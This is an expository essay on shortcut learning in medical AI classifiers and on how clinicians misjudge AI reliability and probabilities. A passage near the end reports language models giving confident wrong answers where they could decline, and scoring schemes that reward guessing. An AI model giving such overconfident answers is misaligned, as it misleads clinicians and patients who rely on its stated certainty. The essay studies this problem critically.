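If s is 90%, d₁ is 5% and d₀ is 30% (all invented values), the risk under present care is 7.5%. That is below the average of about 11% for pneumonia patients in the data that Caruana and colleagues later analysed. A model that predicts 7.5% is accurate and well calibrated. But if the hospital uses the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, s falls to zero and 30% of them die.

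The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

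In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a newer kind of model, which fits a separate curve for the effect of each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. It was at least as accurate as the less interpretable methods they tested. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and the new model revealed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, died less often because they received earlier and more aggressive care.

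Another curve showed a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably don't order the test for people who look well. If so, the model was partly using the doctors' impression that a patient looked well.

Deleting a suspect feature may not solve the problem. The records also listed wheezing, which is common in asthma, so a model retrained without the asthma feature might give wheezing the same protective effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature can change the curves for the features correlated with it.

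### Recognising the hospital

In the pneumonia project, doctors could read the suspicious rule and object to it. An image classifier has no list of rules to read, so researchers have had to find its shortcuts by experiment.

Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia classifiers using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the NIH's hospital and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

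The model did not necessarily get worse when it was used elsewhere. Its area under the curve was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined figure was higher because the measure compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. The published numbers imply that in nearly three-quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave 0.861.

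A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To find out whether pneumonia classifiers take advantage of this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia was present in 5% of every set, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

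| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Area under the curve, same two hospitals | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger clue to the diagnosis, the classifier appeared to perform better in tests at the hospitals that supplied its training images, but it did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern holds whichever training hospital had more cases.

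A model developed for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network identified with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or from the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Portable scanners are a possible cue, because staff use them for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. If the breathless woman from the earlier example had her X-ray taken in bed, a classifier might raise her probability of pneumonia for that reason. The cue would be real evidence of how ill she is, but it would come from the staff's judgement rather than from her lungs.

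### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that their classifiers could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the classifier lost half its predictive performance.

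A drop like this might have another cause, such as milder disease in the new patients, so DeGrave and colleagues altered the images. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive ones. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

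The networks could also detect real signs of COVID-19 in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of the performance to those signs. Classifiers trained on a second set of images, all from one region of Spain, also did well on familiar data and badly on other data.

### Cues that radiologists cannot see

A radiologist who knows about metal tokens can look for them, but some information in an image is invisible to people. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the area under the curve was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe the task is almost impossible.

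The researchers tried to identify the cue the networks used to predict race, but could not. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance (AUC 0.55), and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one-ninth of the image as from the whole. They could also predict it from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

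A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether models do so, and they found no new differences in accuracy between racial groups. Their concern comes from combining their result with earlier work, in which chest X-ray classifiers more often wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy. If race predicts the label in the training data, perhaps because some groups have had less access to diagnosis, a classifier can use it, and a radiologist checking the image would see nothing wrong.

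Makino and colleagues compared radiologists and networks more directly by blurring mammograms to different degrees and giving the same 720 examinations to ten radiologists and a set of neural networks. A radiologist or network whose answers get worse when blurring removes a detail was probably relying on that detail.

Blurring the images harmed the performance of both radiologists and the networks on microcalcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer. On soft tissue lesions, such as lumps, it made the networks less accurate but had almost no effect on the radiologists. Most of the fine detail that the networks had been using lay outside the areas that radiologists marked as most suspicious. Analyzing the two kinds of lesion together would have hidden this difference between the radiologists and the networks.

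However, when Makino and colleagues trained new networks on blurred images, the new networks separated cancerous from non-cancerous soft tissue lesions about as well as the original networks had. So the original networks had relied on fine detail because it was available, even though the task didn't require it. The comparison also rests on few cancers, as only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had one.

### What persists in 2026

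Zech and DeGrave both used DenseNet-121, an old network with about seven million adjustable numbers. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on very varied data and then adapted to particular tasks. The variety could make shortcuts rarer, because no single hospital dominates the data. But *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that a shortcut in the foundation model can pass to every system built on it.

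*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a finding to chest X-rays that had none changed models' predictions for other diseases. The tests covered both older classifiers and foundation models. The team's tool adds one finding, such as a lung mass, to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Radiologists judged about 93% of the edited images realistic.

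In every model tested, adding signs of one disease to an image also changed the scores for other diseases. For instance, adding a lung mass made Ark+, the foundation model least affected overall, rank the patient 20 to 58 percentile points higher for all the other diseases. The models' scores seem to depend partly on how sick the patient looks in general. When a clinician sees a high score for pneumonia, something else in the chest may therefore have caused it.

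Some of the change may be legitimate. When prompted to add fluid in the lungs, the editing tool usually also enlarged the heart, which makes medical sense because heart failure causes both. But it also enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images when prompted to add other findings. A model that then reported an enlarged heart was correct. However, the enlarged hearts can't easily explain a rise in the predicted probability of a hernia.

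Training on both edited and real images reduced the effect and produced a more accurate classifier than training on the same real images alone. But it also overcorrected. Each edited image contained only one added finding, so the new classifier tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. The model with fewer shortcuts is also not necessarily the more accurate one. Ark+ was still more accurate than the new classifier on most tasks in outside data. On Spanish X-rays, for example, its area under the curve for pneumonia was 0.877, against 0.675 for the new classifier.

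### Familiar questions with a different answer

A language model may answer an exam question correctly because it has worked through the case, or because the wording resembles many earlier questions with the same answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in medical questions with "none of the other answers". A model that has worked out the diagnosis should choose the replacement, while one that relies on familiar pairings of wording and answer is likely to choose one of the remaining options.

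The altered question is harder for anyone because it requires ruling out every other option instead of recognising the correct one, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model is pattern matching. Physicians would need to take the same altered test to show how much of a model's difficulty comes from the format.

*MedEinst* (2026) changes the patient rather than the options, altering the evidence that separates two similar diagnoses so that the usual one becomes wrong. It is named after the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops a person from noticing a better one. The researchers examined how GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B failed. Sometimes the chain of thought never mentioned the decisive finding, and sometimes it did but the model settled on the most likely diagnosis without trying to rule that diagnosis out. The more advanced models, such as GPT-5, also produced a false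 mechanism that made the finding fit the wrong diagnosis. This is probably the hardest failure for a clinician to catch, because the decisive finding appears in the text with a plausible explanation.

*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives an example of what such a mistake might look like. A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and the heart tracing shows complete heart block, in which electrical signals no longer pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones. A model that answers "seizure" has given too much weight to the history. A doctor could easily make the same error when the first few features of a case fit an illness script.

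*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports that language models failed at four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant knowledge, because they relied on surface features of the text. It concludes that making models larger will not be enough. The failures were systematic, but tests on one generation of models cannot establish what later ones will do, particularly as developers have changed how they train models as well as their size. In addition, o1 did well on the emergency records from Boston, which are private and very unlikely to have been in its training text. This is evidence against the view that models rely only on surface features.

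All the models in these altered-question tests date from 2025 or earlier. The results show what kinds of mistakes to look for, but not how often current models make them.

### When an unfamiliar cue is a real sign

Clinicians don't know every sign of every disease, so a cue they have never used may still be a good one. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* gives two examples of neural networks finding associations that nobody had known about. Networks can predict blood pressure, smoking and major heart problems from photographs of the retina. They can also use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel, which may help to reduce previously unexplained racial differences in pain.

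Human experts have made such discoveries too. The neonatal nurses found early signs of infection that a sceptical doctor could have dismissed as superstition.

Fine detail in mammograms may be another such cue. Makino and colleagues found that radiologists did not need it for soft tissue lesions, but it may contain earlier signs of cancer. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, studied the rapid overall impression that lets radiologists identify abnormal mammograms more often than chance, even before a lesion is visible. They showed 34 radiologists ordinary mammograms and versions with the coarser structure removed. Some of the mammograms looked normal but came from women who developed cancer two or three years later. Two of the four levels of filtering improved the radiologists' performance on those mammograms.

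The result is somewhat uneven, because the other two levels reduced performance overall and one of them lay between the two that helped. Still, it suggests that some of the information the networks used from outside the suspicious areas could have been medical.

### Telling a shortcut from a discovery

The usual check is to test the model at another hospital, which exposes cues specific to one site, such as a scanner or a style of marker. It can also show that a model that seemed to detect a trait directly was inferring it from other characteristics. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, and the predictions remained accurate at another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. They appeared to rely on other characteristics that differed between the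 racial groups in the data.

However, some shortcuts also work on data from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in external data, so a COVID-19 classifier could rely on these cues and still pass an external test. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes to treat pneumothorax. And if other hospitals also send asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, asthma will be associated with a lower risk of death in their records too.

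Comparing patients who are alike in the suspected cue partly avoids this problem. A pneumothorax classifier that depends on chest tubes will do badly among patients without them, even if its overall accuracy is excellent. Zech and colleagues' separate figures for each hospital provide a similar check, because recognising the hospital cannot help a model distinguish between patients within it. If a model still separates sick patients from healthy ones when the cue is the same for everyone, it must be using something else as well.

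Altering the cue gives more direct evidence, provided the alteration changes nothing else. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches to control for this, and the enlarged hearts in the edited X-rays show that an edit can change more than the cue. Researchers also have to suspect a cue before they can alter it, and for race, Gichoya and colleagues had no single feature to remove.

Altering an image shows whether a model uses a cue, but not whether the cue is medically sound. A classifier should respond to a lung mass added to an image, so its response is a problem only if it is wrong, such as predicting a hernia. To establish that an unfamiliar cue is a real sign, researchers need to show that it predicts an outcome the hospital's habits did not produce, such as cancer confirmed by biopsy years later, across different hospitals and equipment. A biological explanation would strengthen the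 case, although the nurses' cues were useful before anyone could explain them.

None of these checks would fully settle the asthma question. Changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record would show that the model uses the feature, which the researchers already knew. Measuring the risk without intensive care would mean withholding that care from some asthmatic patients at random, which no hospital could ethically do. The doctors at the project meeting resolved the question because they knew where hospitals sent patients with asthma, which was not in the data.

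## How clinicians come to expect the wrong things of a model

A consultant who sees a new registrar diagnose a rare disease will usually trust that registrar with an ordinary chest infection. This inference works well between colleagues because doctors tend to find the same cases hard, and those who can manage the hard ones seldom fail the easy ones. A clinician who sees a language model diagnose the same rare disease may also trust it with a chest infection, but that inference is much less safe.

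*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) sets out the reasoning formally. People assume that the chance of success at a task rises with a person's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. They treat a failure on an easy task as stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. Suppose good doctors get 99% of easy cases and 70% of hard cases right, while weak doctors get 90% and 30% right. A weak doctor is then ten times as likely as a good one to miss an easy case (10% against 1%), but only 2.3 times as likely to miss a hard one (70% against 30%). It therefore makes sense for a missed easy case to do more damage to a doctor's reputation.

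The argument works only if the observer knows which tasks are hard for whoever is doing them. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that, when people judge an AI, they partly substitute what is hard for humans:

perceived difficulty = λ · difficulty for people + (1 − λ) · difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures the degree of "human projection." At 1, a person judges the AI's chance of succeeding at a task purely by how hard the task would be for a human.

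### Easy for people, hard for a model

A model's successes depend on its training data and the form of its input. The classifier that detects chest tubes, for instance, would miss a large, untreated pneumothorax but flag a tiny, treated one that a radiologist might overlook.

Language models show similar gaps. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), about 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short written answers, found that agreement between human markers on a question did not reliably predict how well models marked it. People disagree when a question or its marking guide is ambiguous, whereas models often fail because of children's spelling or the way the text splits into tokens.

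Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for humans, a pattern that none of the people who took the test showed.

In the word puzzles, however, what was hard for people partly overlapped with what was hard for models, so a clinician can't assume that a model will fail wherever a person would succeed.

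### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these inferences directly. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule that turns the observed answer into a new expectation. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles.

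For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one did not change anyone's estimate about the other. People draw no conclusions about arithmetic, for example, from an answer about a television sitcom. But when people did generalise, they did so consistently. A small language model trained on the survey could predict from the text of two questions whether an answer to one would change beliefs about the other, with an area under the curve of 0.81. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones.

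People use these beliefs to decide what to give a model, so a more capable model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets every answer right. The user reasonably concludes that the second model can do all three kinds of math and gives it all three. If the questions are evenly divided, it gets a third of them wrong.

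To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their answers. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, the score for one question is

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

The weight α sets how much an error counts relative to a correct answer. When α is 1, the two count equally, which corresponds to a user who relies on the model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it. When α is 99, the user has to be 99% sure. Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca highest (0.392).

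The reversal is real but small. At the higher threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the figures imply that people would have given either model a slightly better than 60% chance of answering those correctly. Because of the rescaling, GPT-4 also gets no credit for making fewer errors. The result therefore shows that people could not foresee GPT-4's errors any better than a weak model's, not that relying on GPT-4 would lead to more errors overall. The beliefs in this comparison were the small model's predictions of what people would think.

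GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models, and several generations have followed it. The survey questions were about unnamed, hypothetical models, so the findings about people may remain valid longer than the results for GPT-4.

Later experiments agree only in part. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results on the mathematics questions and 222 to predict another person's. People expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that humans find harder, though the decline they predicted was about half as steep as for a person. ChatGPT's actual results did not decline at all. In a second test, parents saw useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some saw errors that a person might make, and others saw equally useless but stranger ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, an answer about where to install it is an understandable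 error, and an answer about baby food is a strange one. The strange errors reduced people's belief in the chatbot by 80% more than the understandable ones, and fewer people then chose to receive a link to it (39% against 49%). Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so projection can also make people reject a good tool.

By contrast, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that errors on easy tasks put people off an AI tool more than errors on hard ones. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten diagrams drawn by the tool, with one, three or five errors among either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid money to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five. Bids averaged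 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with an unfamiliar pattern of errors if the pattern is clear. People don't expect a calculator to hold a conversation, so they don't trust it less because it can't. The pattern was fairly easy to see in the diagrams Anthis and colleagues used, because the errors depended on the number of boxes and arrows. A doctor using a language model on a ward doesn't see its errors laid out in such an orderly way.

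The participants in these three studies came from the general public. Clinicians know far more about which cases people find hard. That knowledge could make them better at noticing when a model's errors don't follow the same pattern, or more inclined to assume that they do.

### Whether experience corrects the expectation

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether practice helps, and found that it did, but less when the AI seemed more like a person. In their experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics question to a human or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with an AI that had a name and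 typed out its answers chose it for everything, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the same AI presented as a "black box". Most people in both groups found the best policy (55% and 73%, respectively).

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked the same of physicians. In their first experiment, 105 physicians, averaging 13 years' experience, imagined treating an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome with a drug still under development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

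The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

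The second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

### How a label hides its own errors

The physicians had the evidence they needed, but their decisions had made it hard to read. The recovery rates and the average share of patients treated imply that a typical physician saw roughly the following:

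| Out of 30 patients in each group | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

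With the working drug, about 19 "highly sensitive" patients recovered and only 14 of the others. The whole difference arose because the physicians had treated more patients in the first group, but it looks like confirmation of the label. To see that the label was wrong, they had to ignore the totals and notice that treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups.

The useless drug produced equal totals, but about 16 "highly sensitive" patients took it and got better, twice as many as in the other group. Such cases make a drug seem to work. A physician could discover that the drug was useless only by looking at untreated patients, and the "highly sensitive" group had just six or seven.

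Vinas and colleagues found some support for this account. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients also rated the drug as more effective in that group. However, their belief in the drug could equally have led them to treat more, and the correlation was weak or absent for "highly sensitive" patients. Only the first experiment measured physicians' trust in the AI, and there trust made no detectable difference to how much they treated.

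A hospital can produce a similar loop. If the breathless woman had scored 4 on CoDE-HF, her doctor might have stopped looking for heart failure and, as with untested heart attack patients, might never have heard of a missed diagnosis. Further tests after a high score expose false alarms, but a low score tends to end the search. Clinicians may therefore see many of a model's false alarms and few of its misses, and conclude that it is overcautious even though it also misses patients. Without feedback on the missed patients, a doctor's sense of when to trust the score fails one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

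### How far the physicians were at fault

The experiments probably make physicians look more gullible than they are. Vinas and colleagues recruited them through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. The disease was invented, and the physicians saw only a label and an outcome for each patient. Without a history, examination or test result, they had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI, and nobody told them whether it had been validated. Most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the label may have been sensible when the physicians knew nothing else.

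Sixty patients also provide only weak evidence. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 14 percentage points in recovery rates about a third of the time. A physician who started with moderate trust in the label could not have ruled out a modest real difference.

Some physicians may also have taken "effectiveness" to mean the percentage of treated patients who recovered, which was 70. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to that figure, and a physician who understood the term this way would have had little illusion about the useless drug. But this can't explain why the same physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other group, since the ratings for the two groups should have matched under either interpretation.

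The effect may not be specific to AI. The same team had earlier found it among members of the public, using labels not explicitly attributed to an AI. Neither new experiment included a group of physicians who received the labels from a human colleague, so they cannot show whether the word "AI" added to the effect.

### How clinicians test a tool for themselves

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to give technical details and performance figures, but the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output. Some clinicians experimented with the systems and developed what Mingels and Penders call "situated, lay forms of expertise", meaning a practical sense of how a tool behaves where they work.

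German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described a similar habit. They typically made their own diagnosis first, then asked a language model to check it or suggest what they had missed. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Unlike the physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome, trainees who form an opinion first have something to compare with the model's answer.

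But clinicians who compare a model's answers with their own test it mainly on cases they can already solve. Doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* gained confidence in the tool when its output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. Agreement with the radiologist is useful evidence because the radiologist may see things the doctor cannot, but agreement with the doctor's own reading is much weaker evidence of how the tool performs on difficult X-rays, where the doctor needs help. Some of the doctors also asked for the tool's sensitivity and specificity, which cover cases they could not have judged themselves.

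Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that experts often report that conventional decision support systems flag patients they already know about. These tools may be most accurate on straightforward cases, where they are least useful. A clinician could then see a tool be right for months and learn little about how it will perform on a complicated patient.

### Answers from a model that does not know

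Good colleagues usually admit when they don't know something, so clinicians may take a definite answer from a language model as a sign that it has the relevant knowledge. This sign is much more reliable in some models than in others.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, one of which is health. A model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

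wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A model that always guesses scores close to 100%, and one that always admits ignorance scores 0%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest score, 4%, in the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

A more accurate model does not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, is the most accurate model on the test, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. By contrast, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate (8%). A clinician who has found a model knowledgeable therefore can't infer that it will indicate when a question is beyond its knowledge.

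The way developers measure a model's success may encourage it to guess. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If the test instead uses a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, a guess with probability p of being right adds 2p − 1 points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

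In medicine, the missing knowledge is often about the patient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then replied. A safe reply would point out the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians rated a sample of 50 replies and judged 46% too confident by majority vote. The average figure from AI judges was only 24%, so a safety claim that relies on them may be too favourable.

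The 46% is a rough estimate. One of the two independent clinicians found 48% of the replies overconfident, and the other found 30%. The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 shortened messages behind the sample, 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. Among the 28 replies to clinical questions that did lack important information, the majority judged half to be overconfident.

What a clinician learns about one model's habits may not apply to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 9, and published an article on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only ten weeks later (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

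## Combining a model's probability with one's own estimate

If CoDE-HF is well calibrated, about 62% of patients who score 62 have acute heart failure. A breathless woman with that score either has it or doesn't, and she also belongs to other groups with different risks, such as patients with the same score whose breathing gets worse when they lie flat. If 80% of those patients have acute heart failure, 62% is still correct for all patients with her score, but it doesn't account for a symptom her doctor knows about.

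An alert contains less information than a score, because it shows only which side of a threshold the patient is on. What it means also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease, and the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No disease | 98 | 882 | 980 |
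| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 patients with an alert have the disease, or about 16%. The alert is still useful, since it raises the estimated risk eightfold, and a patient without one has a risk of only 0.2%. But a clinician who takes "90% sensitive" to mean that a flagged patient is 90% likely to be ill has misread the figure, which is the share of ill patients who trigger an alert. On a ward where 20% of patients had the disease, the same model would produce 180 true and 80 false alerts per 1,000 patients, and a flagged patient would have a 69% chance of being ill.

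### How well clinicians estimate probabilities

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them doctors. One question was how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people, if the test has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so the correct answer is about 2%. The practitioners' median answer was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports the same median answer to this question from 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

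Morgan and colleagues also described patients and asked for the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives the median answers, with the range that the evidence supports in brackets:

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
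| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |

Most of the error was already in the practitioners' estimates before any test. To see whether they also misread the results, Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio that each person had implicitly applied. They divided the odds after the test by the odds before it, where the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. For a positive exercise test, the median ratio was 21, while the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1.0, so a reassuring result typically did not change the estimate. These estimates may affect treatment, since 73% of the practitioners said they would prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray.

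*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) offers a more charitable interpretation, that the practitioners may have reported how ready they were to act, not how likely the disease was. If their private estimates were accurate, their answers would imply that they considered undertreating pneumonia about 16 times as bad as overtreating it. An older study of doctors' attitudes suggests a ratio of about 15. This interpretation may explain some of the inflated answers about patients, but it does not easily explain the answer of 95% to the abstract question, which named no disease or treatment. The same calculation for that answer gives a ratio of more than 900.

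Clinicians also overestimate risk in real patients, but they can still rank those patients usefully. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, doctors and nurses estimated the chance that patients on ventilators would survive for 28 days. When they estimated 60% or less, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher than they predicted. Their estimates still separated survivors from non-survivors fairly well, with areas under the curve of 0.74 to 0.78. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a systematic review, found that surgeons overestimated deaths after operations in five of the six studies that allowed the comparison, but ranked patients acceptably or better.

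Showing clinicians local figures may correct much of the error in their estimates. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* includes interviews with 25 intensive care doctors about a rare form of pneumonia. They overestimated the probability of the disease after a positive PCR test by 22 percentage points before seeing the study's results, and underestimated it by 3 afterwards. The five doctors who were experts on the disease had also overestimated it at first.

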